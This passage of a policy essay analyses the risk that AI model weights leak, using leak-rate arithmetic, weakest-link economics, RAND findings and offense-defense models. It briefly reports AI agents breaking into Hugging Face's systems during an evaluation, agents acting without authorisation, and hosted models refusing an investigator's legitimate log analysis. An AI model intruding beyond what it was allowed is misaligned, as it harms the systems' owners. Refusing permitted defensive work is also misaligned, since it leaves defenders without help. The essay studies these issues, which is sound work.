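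If a danger is purely absolute, all these changes increase the threat from an old leaked model, because more people can run it and get more out of it. The effect on relative danger is harder to predict, because defenders benefit from the same chips and tools and can use them with newer models. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, later improvements also stop giving a thief an advantage, because anyone can improve the open model in the same ways. The open model may also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. If that pattern continued for dangerous abilities, an attacker with a gaming computer would soon have no reason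 to seek out the stolen model.

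## How likely is a leak, and why does denial then fail in one step?

A leak does the most damage when denial would otherwise have lasted for many years, and small risks add up over that time. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in any given year, the probability of at least one leak within five years is about 40 per cent.

### Adding up small risks

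That figure comes from a standard formula for rare events. Each holder *i* has a leak rate λ_i (the Greek letter lambda), the probability per year that it loses control of the weights. If the rate stays constant, the chance that this holder gets through *T* years without a leak is exp(−λ_i*T*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose also that the holders are independent, so that a leak at one doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. The chance that they all get through is then the product of their separate chances. Multiplying powers of *e* adds the exponents, which gives

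chance of at least one leak by time *T* = 1 − exp(−*T* × Σλ_i)

where Σλ_i is the sum of all the holders' rates. Five holders at 2 per cent have a total rate of 0.1 a year. Over five years that makes 0.5, and 1 − exp(−0.5) is 39 per cent.

| Holders | Leak rate of each, per year | Chance of a leak in 5 years | Chance of a leak in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 63% |
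| 5 | 0.5% | 12% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 39% | 63% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Twenty holders together run about the same risk as five holders who are each four times as likely to leak, so a developer can cancel out its security improvements by placing copies with cloud companies, partners and government agencies. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent over ten years, each of five holders would need a leak rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, or one leak in a thousand years.

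Real rates will change as models become more tempting to steal and companies improve their defences. The formula still works if *T* × Σλ_i is replaced by the sum of every developer's rate in each year. Suppose five developers each have a leak rate of 4 per cent a year for three years while they build better protection, then 0.5 per cent a year for the next seven. The ten-year risk is 54 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if they had started at the lower rate. The chance of a leak in the first three years alone is 45 per cent. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and for a model that is already dangerous, much of the risk may come before then.

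### A state that nobody leaves

In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. A public leak of model weights is such a state in practice, because nobody can recall the copies. After the leak, the developer's guards, vaults and isolated networks, which had kept the model from every attacker, no longer keep it from any.

Outmatching usually weakens more gradually. Suppose a country's defences stop 90 of every 100 serious attacks, and then attackers improve until the defences stop only 85. Successful attacks rise from 10 to 15 in every 100, but the defenders can see this happening. They can study the successful attacks, spend more and perhaps get back to 90.

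Denial gives much less warning before it fails. If a developer becomes careless and its leak rate rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, it will most likely see no difference for years. Executives who cut the security budget may even conclude that the cut was justified.

On average, denial also weakens gradually. If each of five holders has a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak each year, the expected time without a leak is 8.8 years out of ten. At 2 per cent, it is 6.3 years. But of two defenders with the same security, one may be protected for all ten years while the other suffers a leak in the second month. A hospital that counted on the average would have no time to prepare if the leak came that early.

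How much the defender loses when weights leak depends on who gets them and how soon an open-weight model would have matched the leaked one.

### The least careful holder

Economists studied this kind of dependence long before anyone worried about model weights. They had usually assumed that when people contribute to something that benefits everyone, the total is the sum of what each person provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other possibilities, including a weakest-link rule under which the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as

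*X* = min *x*_i

where *x*_i is what person *i* contributes and *X* is what everyone gets. A chain works this way, because strengthening one link doesn't help if another one breaks.

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. He compares them to a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point does. Each party gains a value *v* if the system holds and pays a cost *c* for each unit of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, it chooses its effort *x* to maximise

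*v* × *P*(lowest effort of any party) − *cx*

where *P* is the probability that the system holds. Once a party has matched the lowest effort, any more costs it money and achieves nothing. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level of protection for everyone. When parties' costs differ, Varian finds that adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because a newcomer may be the one that finds effort most expensive.

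When several developers have comparable models, denial depends largely on the least secure developer. Four of them might pay for isolated networks and armed guards while a fifth, short of money and trying to catch up, keeps its weights on poorly protected servers. Attackers who steal the fifth company's model have little need for the others.

The leak-rate formula is less extreme than a pure weakest-link rule because every holder adds some risk. Suppose that four developers each have a leak rate of 0.5 per cent a year and a fifth has a rate of 10 per cent. The chance of a leak within five years is 45 per cent. Halving the rate at all four careful developers reduces it only to 42 per cent, while halving the rate at the careless one reduces it to 30 per cent. Hirshleifer allowed for cases between the two extremes by giving smaller contributions more weight than larger ones.

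Varian's parties also care only about whether the shared system holds. AI companies have other reasons to guard their weights, mainly to stop competitors from using them for free, so a careful developer is unlikely to lower its security to match the worst in the industry. But a careless company can still undo the public benefit of that security.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and he thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. If survival depends on everyone doing their part, nobody can leave the job to someone else. That reasoning might persuade a developer that already takes the danger seriously, but it would do little to persuade one that doubts the danger or expects other people to bear most of the harm.

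Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care, under which a court sets a minimum level of effort and a party that falls short must pay for the losses it causes the others. Compensating everyone who suffers from a failure doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because a party that expects full compensation has less reason to be careful itself. RAND's security levels could serve as the minimum for AI companies. But the damage from a leak could exceed everything the company owns, and a developer abroad may be outside the court's reach.

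The least careful holder matters even more when a thief can choose between several targets. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game to the cases that Hirshleifer and Varian described, and uses it to model attacks ranging from insider threats to aggressive worms. If one AI company improves its security, some attackers may give up, but others will turn to a competitor whose model is nearly as good. The competitor's leak rate then rises even though its own security hasn't changed, so the total risk falls by less than the first company's risk does.

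### When holders share suppliers

The formula also assumes that leaks happen independently, but AI companies rent machines from the same cloud providers, install the same software and hire the same contractors. An earlier breach at Mercor helped the forum group find Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the Fireworks breaches exposed several customers through one supplier. RAND lists suppliers as one of its main categories of risk. It also notes that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software and can then use each flaw against another target at very little extra cost.

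When several holders share a supplier, the risk of that supplier failing should be counted once, not once for each holder. Suppose that five holders each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a leak through their own mistakes, and that a supplier they all use has a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that exposes all five at once. The chance of at least one leak in five years is then 43 per cent. Adding the supplier's 1 per cent to each holder's rate would give 53 per cent, because it treats one shared failure as five separate risks.

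If each holder's own risk of a leak stays the same, shared causes make it less likely that at least one leak occurs, but far more likely that every holder suffers one in the same year. With five independent holders, each with a 3 per cent annual risk, the chance of all five leaking in the same year is about one in 40 million. With the shared supplier, it is about one in 100. A leak from all five would include the most dangerous model.

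Shared causes also limit what each company can achieve alone. If all five holders cut their own leak rates from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the five-year risk falls to about 10 per cent. Half of that remaining risk comes from the supplier, and a company cannot reduce it by spending more on its own staff and buildings.

### How secrets fail as insiders multiply

A holder's leak rate depends partly on how many people inside it could cause a leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled a similar problem to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could not stay secret for long. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

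*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The part 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the formula Bostrom and colleagues used for the chance that at least one member of a group acts. Grimes uses it as the yearly rate for the whole group.

He estimated *p* from three real secrets that came out:

| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
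| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

To get these estimates, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. He also used high figures for the number of people involved, which makes each person look more discreet. The lowest value of *p* is therefore meant as a best case for the people keeping the secret. Even at that value, a group could have no more than 1,257 members if it wanted to keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent for ten years.

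Applied to people with access to a set of weights, the formula gives the following chances of a leak in one year.

| People with access | At Grimes's lowest *p* | At his highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 51% |

At the lowest rate, a company where 5,000 people could leak the weights would have the 2 per cent annual risk used earlier. Limiting access to 50 people would reduce that risk about a hundredfold. But the two columns differ by a factor of up to 60, so the formula is much better for comparing a large group with a small one than for predicting when either will have a leak.

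The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction* that its formula works only when the number of people stays the same. For groups that shrank as members died, the paper's graphs showed the total chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible. As Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" The corrected formula adds up the risk over time, which is necessary when the leak rate changes, so the total never falls. The error did not affect the main conclusions, which assumed a constant number of people. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, later applied the corrected formula to growing groups, which are closer to an AI company that keeps hiring.

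Robbins's other criticisms are harder to fix. The estimates are based on only three cases, and the numbers of people are guesses. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire workforce, although perhaps only hundreds of employees, or even tens, knew about the programme. Counting too many insiders makes people look more discreet than they are. All three secrets also came out, and leaving out secrets that held has the opposite effect. Grimes thought the overcounting probably had the larger effect, but he had no data on successful secrets to check this.

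Weights also differ from the secrets in his examples in two ways that suggest a lower *p*. Someone can reveal a surveillance programme in a conversation, but an employee leaking a model has to copy terabytes of data past the company's controls. The people who exposed the three scandals thought they were revealing wrongdoing, and fewer employees would have that motive for publishing a dangerous model. But Grimes considers only exposure by insiders. Weights attract outside thieves too, so a company with very few insiders could still have a high leak rate.

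The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell drastically, for example to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers work with the model through restricted software that prevents them from copying it. The number of people to use in the formula would then be much smaller than the number who work with the weights.

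### What RAND found in 2024

RAND's study remains the usual starting point for judging how hard weights are to steal. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. These fall into nine categories, which cover people, buildings and suppliers as well as computers. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods against real organisations.

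This variety creates a weakest-link problem within a single company also, because many of these routes are independent of each other. RAND warns that better protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company may secure its main servers very well and still lose the weights from a forgotten second copy.

The experts also estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for everyone below leading state hacking groups, but feasible for at least some attackers at or above that level. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore overlook all eight. RAND also calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, a level that isn't designed to stop them.

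These estimates don't provide a leak rate. For most methods, the experts judged an attack on an average technology company with basic security, and a method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never got them. Each score also describes a single operation, and RAND points out that many attempts are more likely to succeed than one.

A security level that defeats most attacks can still leave a high leak rate if states keep trying. An SL4 system should stop "most" standard operations by leading state groups. RAND doesn't give a percentage, but suppose it is 90 per cent and such groups make five serious attempts a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent a year. If the system stops 99 per cent, the chance is still about 5 per cent. These calculations treat all attempts as equally good, which real attempts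 would not be.

The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about strong states. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND thought that the defences needed against such an operation might take around five years to develop. With disagreement this wide, any precise rate of theft by states is hard to defend.

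### The public record since then

By 2024, RAND had identified one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recalled. The models were LLaMA and miqu. Both leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access, so neither is much evidence of how likely a foreign state is to break in.

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. They presumably meant theft from a leading developer, because an intruder did take weights from NovelAI in 2022. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and for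 details of their defences.

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper translated into French, describes Khanna's letters to AI companies. Khanna wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. He added that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, which noted that few thefts of weights were publicly known. If they answered Khanna fully, he could compare the number of attempted thefts with the number of known successes, which outsiders cannot do.

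A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (20 November 2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights, but this is only mild evidence against a theft because the report has a classified annex.

A short record without a confirmed theft is compatible with quite high leak rates. If five companies each had a leak rate of 10 per cent a year, there would be a 22 per cent chance of no leak at any of them in three years. The record is evidence against very poor security, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

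Outside estimates that put the leading developers at about SL3 or slightly below are somewhat more informative. If they are right, weights probably leak more often through secret theft by states than through theft by criminals. AI agents may raise both rates, because they work inside the laboratories and could act there without authorisation. Alper reports that some agents have already done so against outside systems.

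### Protection that may already be gone

So far we have assumed in the arithmetic that defenders notice a leak when it happens, but a theft by a state may stay hidden. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

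A defender may therefore not know whether its denial strategy is still working. Suppose the total rate of secret theft across all holders is 10 per cent a year and each theft takes exactly two years to come to light. If none has come to light, the defender can rule out any theft more than two years old, but the chance of at least one in the past two years is still 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 per cent. If discovery took five years, the chance of an undiscovered theft would be 39 per cent.

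A government that wrongly believes a model is still secret may put off repairing software that the thief is already searching for flaws. If it wrongly assumes that the model has been stolen, it may stop paying for security that still works, and so make a public leak more likely.

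## Can a defender outmatch attackers who have the same model?

After a leak, attackers and defenders can run the same model, but rarely on equal terms. A government or large company has more computing power than most thieves. Its security staff may have worked with the model for months before anyone stole it, and may have a newer one by the time of the attack. Defenders also control the systems that attackers want to enter, so they can read the source code, keep logs and cut off a suspicious connection. These advantages help much more against software attacks than against propaganda or a pathogen.

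### Copying the attacker's strategy

One optimistic argument is that whoever has the most resources can keep its share of power by copying whatever a smaller opponent does. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) for a different threat, in which AI systems with their own goals compete with people who have equally good AI. The assumption is that for any strategy the hostile systems might use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they could in principle divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the hostile systems, and together keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

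The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The second player therefore can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

If the assumption held for stolen weights, thieves with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would gain about 1 per cent of whatever the two sides were competing for. But it fails when attackers want to cause destruction rather than gain a larger share. For example, a government could copy a terrorist group's work on a pathogen, but that would not give it a vaccine.

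Copying also fails when the defender isn't free to do what the attacker does. A criminal gang can try an attack on thousands of strangers' computers and ignore the failures, while a hospital has to obey the law and keep its systems running. Defenders' resources help only if somebody uses them for defence, and most of the world's AI chips are used for other work. An AI system that faithfully follows its owner's instructions will also follow mistaken ones, so a careless owner can lose to a smaller opponent.

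Searching software for flaws comes closer to meeting the assumption, because attackers and defenders do much the same work to find the same flaws.

### How the balance shifts as both sides grow

Even then, the ratio between the two sides' resources doesn't settle the outcome. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. In their model, the attacker gains a "zero day" whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has *N* flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them, the expected number is

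zero days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. For a system with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
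| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When each side has found only a few flaws, the attacker's are mostly ones the defender has missed. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. France did not extend the fortified Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

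A model that searches code cheaply could move both sides down the table. How far they move depends on whether the formula's assumptions hold. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that flaws don't get harder to find until they run out. Programmers do introduce new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them. But two sides with the same model may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender.

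The pattern also holds only if defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) accepts that leading technology companies will, but questions whether other organisations will. A small manufacturer that spends nothing on defence still faces the attackers' advantages in the table, but gets none of the defenders' advantages.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between attackers' and defenders' AI, suggests that even heavy investment in defensive AI may help less than expected. In the model, an attacker's AI can strengthen its attacks and can also undermine the defender's AI, if the defender has any. For example, an attacker can try to deceive an AI agent that inspects incoming files for malware. As the defender invests more, each extra unit of the attacker's investment becomes more effective, so an early defensive advantage can shrink.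 The model shows that this could happen, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice.

### A race for the same flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw that both sides find is harmless, whoever found it first. A real defender can be too late, so it helps to treat the search as a race as well. Suppose the defender has ten times the attacker's computing power, both search at random, and each side's speed is proportional to its computing power. For any given flaw, the defender is first with a probability of 10/11, because it does ten of every eleven units of searching. If the search continues until the two sides have found all *n* flaws, the chance that the attacker is first to at least one is

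1 − (10/11)^*n*

| Open flaws | Flaws the attacker finds first, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9% |

A defender with a head start can repair many of the flaws before the race begins. Repairing 990 of the 1,000 flaws lowers the attacker's chance of at least one successful discovery to 61 per cent. With all 1,000 still open, the defender would need about 1,000 times the attacker's computing power, instead of ten times, to do equally well. Early access to a model can therefore help a defender more than a very large advantage in chips. The remaining risk is still serious, however, because one discovery may be all the attacker needs.

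The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find, that nobody adds new ones, and that everyone is protected as soon as the defender finds a flaw. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the attacker would need a year, on average, to find a given flaw. If repairs take two weeks to reach users, the attacker's chance of finding that flaw before users are protected rises from 9 per cent to about 13 per cent. With ten flaws, the chance of finding at least one in time rises from 61 to 74 per cent, or to over 99 per cent if repairs take six months.

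An attacker can also choose where to search. Suppose the defender has ten times the attacker's computing power but divides it equally among 20 programs, while the attacker puts everything into one. On that program, the attacker has twice the defender's computing power and finds two out of three flaws first.

Using the same model as the attackers may help the defender. If the model led both sides to flaws in the same order, a defender working ten times as fast would find each one first. Real searches would overlap less, because people give the model different tools and instructions and its answers vary between runs.

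### Adding layers

In a well-protected network, an intruder who breaks into one program still has to get past other layers of defence before reaching anything valuable. Suppose that in each of three layers the attacker needs a flaw that the defender hasn't found, and each layer has ten open flaws. The attacker has a 61 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, and so a 23 per cent chance (0.61³) of getting through all three. With five layers the chance is 9 per cent. If each layer had 1,000 open flaws, the attacker would almost certainly get through all five. Layers make a defender's head start more valuable, but they can't replace it.

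Layers also give the defender time to notice an intruder. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyses how the outcome depends on the speed of detection compared with the speed of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has five layers and the intruder is as likely to get through each one as to be caught there. One attempt in 32 will succeed, and there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will. If the defender detects intruders twice as fast, they get past each layer one time in three. One attempt in 243 then succeeds, and the chance over 100 attempts falls to 34 per cent. At the original speed, the defender would need about eight layers to do as well.

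Defenders can also slow attackers down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast data moves, or locking an account after strange behaviour. Attackers often go slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. According to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, it is hard to say whether AI will speed up attack or defence more, since many steps on both sides are already fast.

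### The head start with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations received the model at first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system Linux, among the partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

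Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox as it had two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

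Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic estimates that by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. It gives an average repair time of two weeks, which is too low if it counts only finished repairs, because the other 455 flaws were still open. Anthropic expected more patches within the usual 90 days before disclosure, and thought it had missed some that maintainers made without an announcement. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

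In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed later widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. The ledger counted 37,966 findings of all severities, gave public entries for 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

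The ledger probably misses some repairs. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also seems to cover only the open-source work, so it leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners repaired in their own products. But there is still a backlog. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), maintainers had received reports of 4,866 distinct flaws that the ledger did not mark as fixed. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws because it didn't have enough reviewers.

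Anthropic has since let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which adds to the maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of the company's reports. He rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. curl may be unusually well tested, but his experience suggests that the raw number of findings overstates the danger.

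VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the threat. The low figure could also mean that defenders had a head start and mostly acted before attackers did. The duplicate findings are perhaps more informative. The ledger lists about 1,650 of them, over a fifth of its public entries, and VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the flaws while they waited for repair. If most of the duplicates are independent discoveries, different searchers often find the same flaws. That helps a defender who repairs flaws promptly, but it also means that a flaw left open for months may not stay secret. Attackers would also have reason to steal a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws.

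### When downloadable models came close

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The first clear warning that this time was running out came within four months of Mythos Preview's release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

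On average, Kimi K3 still reached only step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Its overall score for developing attacks was 32 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

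The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success therefore suggests that it could take over a small, poorly protected network once somebody gave it a way in, but not a well-defended one. In late July, large companies still had some of their head start, but the owners of neglected networks may already have lost theirs.

### Why biology is harder

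Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern eventually favours the defender because the defender can cover every point of attack and stop whatever comes through. They left pathogen attacks to future research, and neither condition clearly holds for those attacks.

A software company can write a patch once and send it to millions of machines over the internet. Vaccines take much longer, and an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 16,000-fold in 14 weeks. More computing power speeds up only part of the work of making a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. But trials and production took most of the year, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December.

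*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. It also warns that AI performance may approach a ceiling in some fields. If that happens, newer models give defenders little or no advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage, though one study is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

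Defenders can still make an attacker's materials harder to obtain, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order. They can also stockpile masks and improve ventilation, which would help against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has identified yet. These measures don't require a better model than the attacker's, but they do take money, factories and often years, so a head start in biology is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare physically.

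### Fraud and persuasion

Attacks that work by deceiving people have no equivalent of a patch. Teaching one person to recognise a fraudulent phone call doesn't protect the next person, and someone who resists one call may believe another. Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't analyse such attacks either, but their treatment of missiles may be a better guide here than their model of software flaws. If each defensive missile has a chance *P* of hitting its target, and each attacking missile that gets through has a chance *Q* of doing damage, the expected number of successful attacks is

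*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *A* and *D* are now the numbers of attacking and defending missiles. When both sides grow tenfold, *D*/*A* stays the same and the number of successful attacks grows tenfold. Suppose criminals send a million fraudulent messages, filters stop 90 per cent, and 1 per cent of the rest succeed. That makes 1,000 victims. With ten million messages and ten times as much filtering of the same quality, there are 10,000.

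Defenders can do better where the fraud has to pass through a system they control. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank could check the payment itself, so it didn't need to make the customer harder to fool.

Political persuasion often has no such checkpoint, because nobody has to approve a vote or a change of opinion. A government that blocked persuasive messages would also block a lot of honest argument. Strategy-stealing might work here in Christiano's sense, since a government with more computing power could answer foreign propaganda with more of its own and perhaps keep its share of influence. But few people would call that a successful defence, because both sides would then be using AI to try to manipulate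 citizens.

### When the defender's own model refuses

A defender's extra computing power helps only if its model will do the work. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. They got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code, then collected credentials and moved to other systems. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own and had been taking part in a security evaluation.

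Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, describes how the company responded to an intrusion. AI software that screens security alerts helped detect the intrusion. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with AI agents, staff first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. This required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The services blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

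The company switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it said usually takes days. It said this also protected privacy, because neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it had to leave the company. It advises other defenders to test a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an emergency. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it passed its feedback to the companies concerned.

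If refusals wasted nine tenths of a defender's effort, it would find flaws no faster than an attacker with a tenth of its computing power. With ten open flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one first would rise from 61 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Switching to an open-weight model avoids refusals but means using a weaker model. That may matter little for reading logs, but it would matter more to a company trying to find its own flaws before somebody with a stolen frontier model did.

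Developers are trying to solve this with trusted access, which gives approved users fewer restrictions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic also offers qualifying security teams the tools that its partners used with Mythos Preview. Organisations have to apply before they need the help, which favours those that already employ security staff. Each approved account also gives attackers another set of credentials to steal, as the Mythos Preview intrusion showed.

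## How much should a defender rely on denial?

A government that fears a leaked model can spend money on guarding the weights or on defences that would limit the damage after a leak. It will usually want some of both, and simple arithmetic helps to show how much to spend on each.

### The arithmetic of leaks and preparation

Suppose that attackers have a probability *p* of getting hold of a dangerous model within some period. If nobody has prepared, they will do damage *D* with it. Preparation removes a share *r* of that damage. The expected loss is

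expected loss = *p* × (1 − *r*) × *D*

Denial lowers *p*, while preparation raises *r*. Preparation includes outmatching as well as measures that involve no AI, such as stockpiling masks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "societal adaptation" for much the same thing, which is reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation because controlling who builds and obtains advanced AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

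In this example, *D* is 100 and *p* is 0.4, which is roughly the chance of at least one leak in five years if five holders each have a 2 per cent chance of a leak per year.

| | No preparation (*r* = 0) | Preparation removes half the damage (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4 | 40 | 20 |
| *p* = 0.2 | 20 | 10 |

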